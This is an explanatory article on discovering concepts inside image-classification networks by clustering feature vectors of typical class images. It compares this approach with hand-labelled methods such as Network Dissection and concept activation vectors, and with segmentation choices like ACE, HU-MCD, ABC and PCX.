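# Finding neural-network concepts by clustering typical images of a class, as an alternative to hand labelling

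## What a concept dictionary is and why people want one without hand labels

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a category, such as "zebra" or "ski resort". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with constants adjusted by training on many example pictures. The network computes many intermediate numbers before it returns a category, and some of these numbers track patterns that people also recognise, such as wheels, stripes or sky. A *concept*, in this literature, is a recurring visual pattern that the network represents. A *concept dictionary* is a set of such concepts, each tied to example images or to a place or direction among the network's internal numbers. Researchers can build a dictionary by choosing the concepts in advance and marking examples by hand, or by collecting typical pictures of a class,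 grouping the pictures' internal numbers by similarity, and seeing which groups result.

### From pixels to feature vectors

A colour photograph 224 pixels square is stored as about 150,000 numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional network, the kind used in early work on concept dictionaries, passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer has many filters, or *units*. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the layer's input. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and usually sets negative totals to zero. The result is the unit's *activation* at that position, which is high where the input resembles the filter's pattern. The next layer's filters slide over these activations, so they respond to arrangements of patterns, and each one covers a larger part of the original picture.

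VGG-16, a network from 2014, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three layers that combine their output into a classification. The last convolutional layer represents a 224-by-224-pixel image as a 14-by-14 grid, with 512 activations at each position. Those 512 numbers are the position's *feature vector*, which describes the patch of the image that feeds into it. The vectors from all the positions can also be joined into one long vector for the whole image.

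Units respond to different patterns at different depths. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) counted the units that people could describe in words in AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers. In the first layer, 36 of 57 such units responded to colours, 19 to textures and only 2 to objects. In the fifth, 114 of 194 responded to objects. Networks also learn some patterns without being given labels for them. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The training labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but none for airplanes, yet one unit in the last convolutional layer responded to airplanes. A threshold on that unit's activation separated airplane classes from other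 objects in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

Feature vectors that lie close together come from images that look alike because each number in the vector records how strongly one pattern is present, so two patches with nearly the same numbers contain nearly the same patterns. Images that look alike can still have very different pixel values. Shifting a striped shirt by half a stripe changes almost every pixel but barely changes the activation of a unit that responds to stripes. A figure in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper, illustrates this by showing test photographs beside the training photographs with the nearest feature vectors.

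Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They showed people a small image patch and two distorted copies of it (blurred, recoloured or warped, for example) and asked which copy was closer to the original. Distances computed from three trained networks agreed with the human judgements 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for plain pixel distance. People agreed with each other 73.9% of the time, so the networks closed roughly a third to a half of the gap between pixel distance and human agreement. Networks with random weights did little better than pixel distance.

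That is decent evidence, but for a narrower claim than a concept dictionary needs. Choosing between two damaged copies of one patch is a different task from recognising that two different wheels are both wheels. Zhang and colleagues also combined distances from several layers, whereas people who cluster image pieces often measure distance in a single late layer. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether judging similarity requires deep features at all, and cites evidence that a network can match human perception less closely as it gets better at classification. That nearby feature vectors come from similar images is therefore a working assumption, and anyone who clusters the vectors has to check it on the resulting groups.

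### What an entry looks like

The simplest dictionary entry for the concept "wheel" is a set of examples, such as twenty crops of wheels from different photographs. A person can understand the entry at a glance, but it gives a computer no rule for recognising other wheels.

A *cluster centre* provides such a rule. It is the average, c, of the crops' feature vectors. A new patch with feature vector x counts as showing a wheel if the distance ‖x − c‖ is small enough.

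An entry can also be a *direction*, a vector v of length one. The score of a new patch is then the dot product x · v, which measures how far x extends along v and leaves out everything at right angles to it. A patch with a wheel and a lot of grass may therefore score high along the wheel direction even if it lies far from the wheel centre. A single unit is a special case, a direction that runs along one axis.

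These forms are easy to convert into one another. Averaging examples gives a centre, contrasting them with other images gives a direction, and searching a photo collection for the images whose vectors are nearest a centre (or furthest along a direction) gives examples again. Researchers nearly always show the examples as well, because readers can't interpret a list of 512 numbers.

### Two ways of using hand labels

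Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Network Dissection*, starts from pictures in which people have already marked what is where. The team merged five labelled collections into one dataset, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"). Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in their talk on *Network Dissection*, gave its size as 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, of six kinds:

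| Kind of label | Classes | Average image samples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The class counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because one word can appear under more than one kind. Every class corresponds to an English word. Most labels outline their concept pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels cover whole images. Software assigned the colour names. A pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

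To name a unit, Bau and colleagues run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position. They keep only the highest 0.5% of activations and enlarge the resulting map to the size of the photograph, which gives a region M where the unit is strongly active. They then compare M with the labelled region L of each concept by *intersection over union*, the area that both regions share divided by the area that either one covers, with both areas summed over the images:

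IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The unit takes the name of its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, but Bau and colleagues report that changing it affects the number of named units and not the ranking of the networks. In the talk's example, an AlexNet trained on scenes, 81 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer exceeded the threshold. They covered only 40 distinct concepts because several units can match the same one, as two did with "mountain".

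Single units line up with more distinct concepts than random directions do. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of such a layer, which leaves all its information intact, the number of distinct concepts that lined up with an axis fell by 80%. In their 2020 paper, they replaced the hand-drawn outlines with a segmentation model, a program that outlines objects automatically, and scored units against 1,825 concepts. This avoids drawing outlines by hand but still requires a list of concepts.

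*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed *concept activation vectors*, for which the user supplies the concept. An analyst interested in stripes gathers photographs of striped things and random photographs. The network turns each photograph into a feature vector x at a chosen layer. The analyst then fits a linear classifier, a rule of the form w · x + b > 0 that separates the striped examples from the random ones. The concept activation vector is w, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points to the striped side. The network needs no retraining, and Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with 30 images from a search engine.

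The procedure always returns a direction, even if the examples are random. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the fit, typically 500 times, and discarding concepts whose influence on the output is inconsistent. The direction also reflects whatever the examples have in common, intended or not. When they fitted a direction to pictures of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the three highest-ranked pictures showed pinstripes.

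### The case against labelling first

Labelling concepts by hand takes work. Singh, Gupta and Efros (2012), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches*, objected that every object, part or attribute needs its own hand-marked training data. Even a modest set of concepts can require a lot of labelling. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, found vehicle parts automatically, but to check them they had to annotate roughly 10,000 images of six kinds of vehicle, with 35 defined parts for cars alone. Concept activation vectors weaken this objection because they need only a few dozen pictures per concept, though somebody still has to collect those pictures for each new concept.

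Even when examples are easy to obtain, people can only ask about concepts that occur to them. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, point out that the number of possible queries is unlimited and that users may fail to choose the right ones. For the class "basketball", the most important concept their automatic method found was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training images they inspected, 48 contained a jersey. An analyst working from a list might well have tried only the ball, the hoop and the court.

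Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden. Their check with human raters suggests that this happens often in early layers. In AlexNet's fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names. In its first layer, they accepted only 37%, compared with 82% of descriptions written by people. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure to Broden's limited range of colours and textures. The 175 unnamed units in the talk's AlexNet may likewise respond to something for which Broden has no word, or to nothing recognisable, and we can't tell which from the score. More recently, Kumar and Ahuja argued in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that any fixed vocabulary may bias an explanation and miss important parts of what the model computes.

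A word can also name a clear category with plenty of training data and still make a poor visual detector. Singh and colleagues give the example of "wall", because most walls are plain.

Still, hand labels give each concept a name, whereas someone has to decide what to call a cluster of image crops. Labels also fix where a concept begins and ends. The method of Ghorbani and colleagues returned separate groups for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, and nothing in the groups determines whether a dictionary should have one ocean entry or three. A labelling scheme settles this by convention. Finally, a fixed list of labels makes networks comparable. On the project page for *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues could rank ResNet above VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet for interpretability because they tested every network against the same Broden concepts. Two separately clustered dictionaries have no common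 entries to count. Labelled datasets do contain errors, so the fixed list is an imperfect standard.

### The automatic route

With clustering, people examine and name concepts after the groups have been found, rather than defining them beforehand. Researchers collect typical pictures of a class, divide them into pieces, pass the pieces through the network, record a feature vector for each piece and group the vectors that lie close together. A group that recurs across many pictures becomes a dictionary entry. Its pieces serve as examples, the average of their feature vectors is the cluster centre, and a linear classifier trained on those vectors can provide a direction. "Without labels" here means without *concept* labels. The pictures usually still have class labels, and the network was usually trained on labelled pictures.

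The idea is older than its use for explaining networks. In 2012 Singh and colleagues wanted better building blocks for describing images, so they clustered patches by hand-designed features that summarise the directions of edges. Plain clustering often grouped patches that did not look alike, so they alternated it with training a detector for each group, which captured the similarity that the features missed. Wang and colleagues instead used a network's features to measure similarity. They clustered the feature vectors at the grid positions of VGG-16, one object class at a time, and called the clusters "visual concepts". By their own rough estimate, about 70% of these were visually tight, against about 30% of single filters. Because the clusters are made of VGG-16's feature vectors, they are evidence about the network as well as about the object class.

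In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues introduced Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), a method whose only purpose was explanation. ACE cuts each picture into segments at three levels of detail, so that a dictionary entry can be a texture, a part or a whole object. It then clusters the segments and applies the importance test of Kim and colleagues to each cluster, using the cluster's segments in place of examples supplied by a user. Kumar and Ahuja trace later work from ACE through methods that replace clustering with matrix factorisation to sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild each feature vector from a few entries in a large dictionary.

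## Choosing the images that stand for a class

Clustering can only find concepts that appear in the images it starts from, so the choice of images determines much of the result. *Canonical images* are images chosen to represent a class because they are typical of it. Papers in this area define "typical" in several ways, so two researchers who both cluster typical images of zebras may be using quite different photographs.

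### Five meanings of "canonical"

The simplest choice is a random sample. For ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues drew 50 training images at random from each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They considered 50 enough because a class's concepts tend to appear in many of its images. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) kept 50 as the default in an interactive tool built on ACE. A random sample tends to include whatever is common in the collection, including backgrounds and things that accompany the object, such as basketball jerseys.

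Other researchers take the images that a network classifies most confidently. *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) used, for each class, the three correctly classified images to which the convolutional network ResNet-50 gave the highest probability. On average, 115 networks more accurate than ResNet-50 classified 99.4% of these images correctly. The images are therefore easy for good networks in general, but other networks might not have picked the same three. Choosing by confidence favours images that are easy for the network, and a network can also become confident about an odd image by memorising it during training.

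A third option is to average the feature vectors of all the images in a class and take the images closest to that average. This favours images that resemble many others. It works less well for a class with several distinct looks, because the average may fall between them. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) describes a variant with many centres. It takes feature vectors from a network trained without labels and groups them with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into K clusters by placing each point with its nearest cluster centre. An image counts as typical if it lies close to any of the centres. The most typical images were highly similar and redundant, and the least typical looked like outliers.

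Researchers who study single units often rank a whole image collection by one unit's activation and keep the top few images. These images stand for the unit and may come from many classes. They over-represent whatever activates the unit most strongly.

Finally, a computer can generate the images. In the older technique, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise a unit's activation. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) lists its drawbacks: the pictures are abstract, they show few of the patterns a unit responds to, and two runs can give different pictures for the same unit. Newer text-to-image models produce realistic pictures, but somebody has to supply the concept first, so these models are better suited to checking a dictionary than to building one.

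### Measuring how typical an image is

In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) scored images with five measures and looked at where the measures agreed, instead of defining "typical" in advance.

| Measure | An image counts as typical if |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | only a large change to its pixels makes the network change its answer |
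| Holdout retraining | the network's output for it barely changes after further training on other images |
| Ensemble agreement | networks of different sizes, trained on different parts of the data, give similar outputs for it |
| Model confidence | such networks give their top answer a high probability on average |
| Privacy-preserving training | networks still classify it correctly after training with noise that hides the influence of individual examples |

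The five measures were strongly correlated on ImageNet and on three smaller datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Carlini and colleagues also compared the measures with human judgement on the smaller datasets. They showed 400 people grids of nine images from one class and asked some for the best example and others for the worst. These choices correlated with every measure. In a side study, 50 people who saw identical grids agreed 80% of the time on the worst image but only 27% of the time on the best, where random choice would give 11%. People apparently find it much easier to pick out the image that doesn't belong than the most typical one. This is a reason to build a canonical set by removing odd images, and to put little weight on which image ranks first.

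The cases where the measures disagree matter for a concept dictionary. Carlini and colleagues call images "canonical prototypes" only if they rank among the most typical on all five measures. "Memorized exceptions" score high on agreement and confidence but low on the other three, like a dress-shaped item labelled "shirt" in Fashion-MNIST. "Uncommon submodes" score high on the other measures but low on the one based on privacy-preserving training, because the noise added during that training obscures small groups. In MNIST, these included every digit 1 written with serifs. A serif is the kind of part a dictionary should list, but clustering the canonical prototypes would never find it, because they exclude those digits by definition.

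Later work supports the general idea but casts doubt on the exact rankings. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared ten scores of how difficult a training image is, including ensemble agreement and holdout retraining, on CIFAR-10. A single underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation, so the scores mostly measure the same thing. But they were noisy. When a score was averaged over five training runs and then over five others, an image's rank typically changed by 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000, or 3% to 10% of the dataset. When the images were split into an easy half and a hard half, 5% to 20% of them were classified differently by the two sets of runs. Easy images generally had steadier scores than hard ones, so the noise may matter less for choosing typical images.

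The scores also depend on the network's design. For most of the scores they tested, Kwok and colleagues could perfectly distinguish VGG-16 from ResNet-20 using the scores of just eight images. Carlini and colleagues had reported that their measures gave much the same results across designs, and had rejected a measure based on how early a network learns an image because its results varied with the design. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kwok and colleagues included a score of the rejected kind and used published values for the two measures from 2019, so they did not test those two on new designs.

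In practice, distance to a centre can stand in for the five measures with less computation, since it needs only one trained network and no retraining. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) also supports its use. The study rotated the feature vectors of many networks into a shared space and measured how closely the networks' vectors agreed for each image. They agreed more for images near the centre of their class and less for cluttered or atypical ones. A dictionary built from central images is therefore more likely to hold for other networks, and less likely to reflect peculiarities of the one under study. These images are typical for networks but not necessarily for people, since the study found no significant relation between this agreement and how memorable, nameable or recognisable people had found the images.

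### What the most exciting images leave out

Network Dissection names a unit from its strongest activations alone. La Rosa and colleagues' method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, also uses the weaker ones. They collected the non-zero activations of one unit at a time in the last layer of ResNet-18 and divided them into five clusters with k-means. Because activations are single numbers, each cluster is a range of values, and the five ranges run from weakest to strongest. For each range, an algorithm searched for the combination of three hand-labelled concepts, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", that best overlapped the regions where the unit's activation fell in that range. A shortcut for estimating the overlap reduced the search time from over an hour to under two minutes per unit. The names still depend on which labelled dataset the search uses.

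The weakest activation range was mostly uninformative. In 93% of 128 randomly chosen units, it received a stock label made of colours or very general concepts, the same kind of label the algorithm returned for untrained networks. The share of units with such labels fell to 37% in the second range, 1% in the third and zero in the top two. The third and fourth ranges therefore carry specific content that a study of only the strongest activations would miss. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

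La Rosa and colleagues judged by inspection that about 85% of units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. Mu and Andreas, whose method they extended, had put the share at 31% for the strongest activations alone. La Rosa and colleagues call their figure an indication because the judgement is subjective. The criterion is also strict, since one unrelated label in any of the five ranges is enough for a unit to count. Even in the strongest range, the labels covered only 22% of the activations on average, so they are rough summaries at best.

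*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still uses only the strongest activations, but does not assume that they all have the same cause. The method first discards units that are not selective enough, defined as those whose 99th-percentile activation is less than ten times their median. For each remaining unit, it takes the 20 images that activate the unit most, crops each to the region that activates it most, and clusters the crops by their feature vectors. It chooses the number of clusters using a standard measure of how compact and well separated they are. It then uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to pick the two best-fitting concepts for each cluster from a fixed list.

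The last step tests these names. A text-to-image model generates new pictures of each proposed concept, and the *activation rate* is the share of those pictures that push the unit into the top 1% of its usual activations. For one unit in ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the beards and 98% for the coat, so the beards probably appeared in the top images by coincidence.

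Across the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the new method's mean activation rate was 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that also names units with CLIP. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because its verification step removes proposals with low activation rates before the final average. Without verification, the rate was 72.87%, still clearly higher than CLIP-Dissect's. Without clustering, it was 81.52%, so separating the patterns added about five points. The results also depend on which images the generator can produce well. The rate was 75.45% for a network trained on satellite photographs, which the generator imitates poorly, and 84.40% for a network trained on ordinary scenes.

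Ji and colleagues object that using weak activations leads to ambiguous interpretations. The stock labels in the weakest range support this, but those in the third and fourth ranges do not. Ji and colleagues' method also uses only the top 20 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, or 0.04%.

### How many images are enough

If a concept appears in a share p of a class's images, a random sample of n images will include np that show it, on average, and will miss it altogether with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a concept that appears in 4% of the images, ACE's sample of 50 would include 2 that show it, on average, and the chance of including none is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%. A sample of 500 would include about 20.

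| Share of images with the concept | Expected in 50 | Chance of none in 50 | Expected in 500 | Chance of none in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | under 0.1% | 250 | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5% | 50 | under 0.1% |
| 4% | 2 | 13% | 20 | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 61% | 5 | 0.7% |

A concept that appears only once or twice in the sample rarely forms a group. If a group needs pieces from at least five images to be noticed, a concept found in 4% of the class's images has only about a 5% chance of reaching that number in a sample of 50.

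A larger sample doesn't solve the problem if the clustering method discards rare groups. ACE keeps a group if its pieces come from more than half of the images. It keeps a group from fewer than a quarter of the images only if the group has more than twice as many pieces as there are images in the sample. With 50 images, our concept would need over 100 pieces from 2 images. With 500, it would need over 1,000 pieces from 20. Either way, each image containing the concept would have to supply an average of more than 50 of the 145 pieces ACE cuts it into. Ghorbani and colleagues intended this because they regard a pattern confined to a few images as unrelated to the class. Finding rare concepts therefore requires a lower threshold as well as a larger sample, for example by keeping any group with pieces from at least ten images.

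These calculations also assume a random sample. If the images that show the concept are atypical, as the serif 1s are, a canonical set will contain fewer of them than the formula predicts, and perhaps none at any sample size.

### The price of typical images

Typical images resemble one another, so their pieces tend to form tight clusters that people can recognise quickly. But using only typical images leaves out rare parts and odd cases, and with them much of the evidence about why the network makes mistakes. Accuracy on the confident images of Idrissi and colleagues was 99.4%. With three images for each of 1,000 classes, a network with that accuracy gets only about 18 of the 3,000 wrong, which leaves few errors to study.

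To find out where errors occur, Idrissi and colleagues had people compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with the three confident images of its class and mark which of 16 factors, such as pose, lighting and background, differed. For a vision transformer (a newer design than the convolutional network) with 84% accuracy, differences in texture, objects blocking the view and unusual subcategories, such as a different breed of dog, were each about twice as common among the mistakes as in the whole set. A dictionary built from the confident images would contain few examples of these.

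A reader can check for this by rerunning the clustering on images that the network misclassifies and comparing the two dictionaries. A group that appears only in the second run suggests something that was not visible in the canonical images. Huang and colleagues show what such inspection can find, using worked scenarios rather than a controlled test. For the class "zebra", the most influential concepts were stripe patterns. In a photograph that the network had misclassified as a llama, the zebras were very small and the main concepts were grass and sky. The dictionary was accurate for typical zebras, but it did not show what happens when the stripes are too small to detect.

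ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a network with 84% accuracy misclassifies about 8 of them, far too few to cluster. Pooling mistakes from several related classes helps, as does adding images that the network classified correctly but with low confidence. Some of the apparent mistakes will be labelling errors in the dataset. Huang and colleagues found 11 images labelled "tiger cat" that the network had classified as "tiger", and all 11 appeared to show tigers.

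## Dividing the images and reading out the network's representation

A photograph of a zebra may contain grass, sky and a second zebra, and a single feature vector for the whole picture mixes all of them. Researchers usually divide the images into pieces first to get separate dictionary entries for stripes and grass. The size and shape of the pieces limit which concepts can appear. Cutting can also alter the feature vectors, and the clusters then partly reflect how the researchers cut the images.

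### Reading vectors from the grid

The simplest approach leaves the image in one piece. Wang and colleagues cropped each photograph to the vehicle, using boxes that people had drawn, and resized it so that the shorter side was 224 pixels. They passed the result through VGG-16 and took the feature vectors at random positions on a layer's grid, ignoring where each position lay in the picture. With a 14-by-14 grid, a single pass gives 196 vectors, one per patch, all from an ordinary photograph with nothing removed.

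The drawback is that the patches ignore the edges of objects. All patches from one layer have the same size and spacing, so a patch may contain half a wheel and some road. A patch is also only a rough guide to what its vector describes, because pixels near the middle usually affect the activations more than those at the border. In VGG-16's deepest layers, some clusters looked loose when Wang and colleagues displayed whole patches, but tighter when they displayed only the pixels most responsible for the activations. Someone who judges clusters by whole patches might throw out good ones.

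### Cutting out segments

ACE instead cuts along visible edges. It uses SLIC, an algorithm that joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour into segments called superpixels. ACE runs SLIC three times on each image, for 15, 50 and 80 segments, to get its three levels of detail. Ghorbani and colleagues preferred superpixels to a trained segmentation network because superpixels are quick to compute and work at any level of detail. They accepted that some segments would be meaningless or would contain several things at once.

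Inception-V3, the network Ghorbani and colleagues studied, takes images of one fixed size. ACE therefore enlarges each segment to that size without preserving its proportions, and fills the area outside the segment's outline with a mid-grey that counts as zero input for this network. Enlarging helps by removing differences in size, so ACE grouped two car windows together even though one was twice as big as the other. But it distorts shapes, so a zebra's leg may come out as wide as it is tall. The researchers found that this worked well enough in practice, though they noted that it suits networks whose features change little with scale and proportions. The method is also slower than reading a grid, since 50 images give 7,250 segments and each needs its own pass through the network.

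The main fault is that a stretched segment on a grey background is unlike anything in the network's training data. Its feature vector may encode the outline and the grey area as well as the contents. Two segments could then end up in the same cluster because both are thin diagonal slivers, even if one shows fur and the other a fence.

The best evidence that filler matters comes from work on a different problem. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded how the predictions of a ResNet-50 changed. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions had largely lost any connection with the original class. With half of each image black, they shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword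 puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. Other fill colours and superpixel-shaped holes led to similar conclusions.

The filler colour also matters. Jain and colleagues applied LIME, a method that scores image regions by switching them off, with eight different fill colours. For the ResNet, the most important regions found with one colour agreed with those found with another hardly more than random choices would. Training the network on images with missing squares reduced the problem considerably, but this produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to explain.

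Jain and colleagues studied predictions, not clusters. But a network computes its prediction from the activations in its late layers, so filler that changes the predicted class must also change those activations, and ACE clusters activations from a late layer. It is less clear how much this distorts ACE's groups. If every segment has similar filler, some of the effect may be the same for all of them and leave the distances between them unchanged. A researcher can check by repeating the clustering with a different fill colour and seeing which groups appear again.

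### Crops and masks without filler

The easiest way to avoid filler is to use rectangles. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) takes random square crops and enlarges them to the network's input size. Fel and colleagues argue that crops suit current networks because training routinely crops and recombines images, so an enlarged crop is a familiar kind of input. CRAFT then describes each crop as a mixture of concepts instead of placing it in one cluster. Like grid patches, random squares cut through objects, and many contain several things or nothing of interest.

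Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, kept the irregular segments and changed how the network processes them. Their method, HU-MCD, gets its segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines the objects and parts in an image. They ran SAM on 400 images per class, used its finest division of each image and dropped any segment that covered less than 1% of the image.

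To process a segment without filler, HU-MCD adapts a scheme that Balasubramanian and Feizi proposed in 2023. The network receives the image and a mask marking the segment's pixels. After each layer, the scheme discards the activations that depend only on pixels outside the mask, so the network in effect runs on an irregularly shaped image.

Positions along the segment's edge are harder, because a filter there covers pixels on both sides. The original scheme fills a narrow band outside the edge with averages of the neighbouring pixels inside it. SAM's masks follow outlines so closely that this would erase the outline, and a tyre surrounded by this fill would become a uniform dark area. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore run the first convolutional layer on the complete image and mask only its output. In ResNet-50, the filters in that layer are 7 pixels wide, so the activations at the edge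 include a thin strip of the real surroundings. In large background segments, this strip would trace the outline of the missing object, so they shrink any mask that covers more than a quarter of the image by the width of the filter. They describe the arrangement as pragmatic but imperfect.

They tested the resulting groups on 41 people. For each question, participants saw an image with one region highlighted, next to five groups of example pieces from the same class, and had to say which group the region belonged to, choosing up to three groups or none. Each person answered five questions for each of three methods: HU-MCD, ACE, and MCD (Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery), an earlier method that clusters vectors from the grid.

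| Method | Image pieces | Correct answers | Groups that people found recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | SAM masks, no filler | 70.24% | 67.12% |
| ACE | superpixels on grey | 42.93% | 45.66% |
| MCD | grid positions | 31.22% | 50.34% |

Choosing a group at random would be right 20% of the time, and the study excluded anyone who scored below that. People recognised half of MCD's groups but could barely match regions to them. Grobrügge and colleagues say this is because many of MCD's groups for a class looked alike. When they counted only groups that a participant had described differently from one another, the recognisable share fell to 38.43% for MCD and 61.03% for HU-MCD.

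The large gap between HU-MCD and ACE doesn't show the effect of masking, because the two methods also differ in how they segment the images and cluster the segments. Grobrügge and colleagues credit SAM with making the groups easy to tell apart, since it learned from outlines annotated by people. Measuring the effect of masking would require keeping SAM's segments and the clustering method fixed and changing only the filler. SAM also brings back a form of human labelling. Nobody has to name the concepts, but people's ideas of where an object or part ends influence which pieces are available for clustering. If the network relies on a pattern that crosses those boundaries, HU-MCD may split that pattern up.

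### Regions chosen by activation

SLIC and SAM divide an image in the same way whichever network the researcher wants to explain. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, let the network's activations determine where to cut. Their method, Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), works on one image at a time:

1. It passes the image through the network and collects the *feature map* of each unit in the last convolutional layer, which is the grid of that unit's activations across the image.
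2. It groups the maps that are active in similar places and averages each group. This leaves 3 to 8 maps per image.
3. It runs SLIC on each averaged map, again at three levels of detail, and selects the one segment that best covers the most active 5% of the map without including much inactive area.
4. It draws a rectangle around the segment and cuts that rectangle out of the original photograph.

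The crops are rectangular, so they need no filler. They don't need resizing either, because ABC uses a version of the network that accepts images of any size and averages the activations over all positions. Crops of different shapes therefore keep their proportions and still give vectors of the same length. ABC also produces far fewer pieces than ACE's 145 per image.

Bianchi and colleagues compared ABC with CRAFT in an online game. Each of the 40 questions showed an example image and three groups of five images, and participants chose the group that matched the example. They could also choose two groups, earning half a point if one was correct. The 216 participants averaged 94.91% on ABC's groups and 69.33% on CRAFT's. Guessing would give about 33%. People with and without machine-learning experience scored almost the same.

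This is good evidence that people find ABC's groups easier to tell apart than CRAFT's. But part of the difference probably comes from ABC removing incoherent groups and merging similar ones, rather than from the crops. CRAFT returned its default of ten groups, some of which overlapped, and Bianchi and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for its lower score. They did not test padded segments, so we can't use their study to compare ABC with ACE. ABC's 94.91% also can't be compared directly with HU-MCD's 70.24%, because the HU-MCD study offered five groups instead of three and scored the answers differently.

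ABC only measures where activations are high, so its regions may include areas that the network does not use for its prediction, although Bianchi and colleagues write that it ignores such areas. For example, a unit can respond strongly to grass without affecting the score for "zebra". ABC also selects only the top 5% of each averaged map, so it may miss weaker activation patterns, which La Rosa and colleagues found to be informative.

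### Whole images, described by what mattered

In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) directly address the difference between how active a unit is and how much the network uses it. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), keeps each image whole and replaces the activations with *relevance scores*, which estimate how much each unit contributed to a particular class's score.

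They compute relevance with a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the class score and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, give the basic rule, which (leaving out a small term that prevents division by zero) is

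Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i multiplied by the weight that connects it to unit j in the next layer. Suppose unit j has a relevance of 6 and receives 2 from one unit and 1 from another. The first then gets a relevance of 4 and the second gets 2, so the total stays the same. Adding the scores over all positions gives one number per unit. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the image becomes a vector of 512 relevance scores.

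Clustering these vectors groups images by the combination of patterns that contributed to the prediction. One group of flamingo images, for example, contained birds standing in water. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevance separates images better than activation does. They took eight similar classes, such as eight kinds of cat, formed one group per class and assigned new images to the most likely group. With relevance scores, 56% of the assignments were correct for VGG-16, 67% for ResNet-18 and 71% for EfficientNet-B0, compared with 25%, 42% and 36% with average activations. Guessing would give 12.5%.

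Some of that advantage comes from the fact that relevance starts from the score of one class, so the vector contains information about the class that plain activations lack. The test shows that relevance is better for sorting predictions, but it is weaker evidence that relevance gives better concepts. For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, groups based on activations changed less than those based on relevance when Dreyer and colleagues used different subsets of the images.

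Whole images can reveal patterns that no segment would isolate. In ImageNet's "carton" class, the most characteristic pattern was a grey Chinese watermark that covered entire photographs and had no outline for SLIC or SAM to find. Another set of carton images contained cats sitting in boxes, and cat features raised the network's score for "carton". However, a PCX group doesn't correspond to a single concept, so a person has to look up its most relevant units one by one, with example images for each, to find out which patterns define it.

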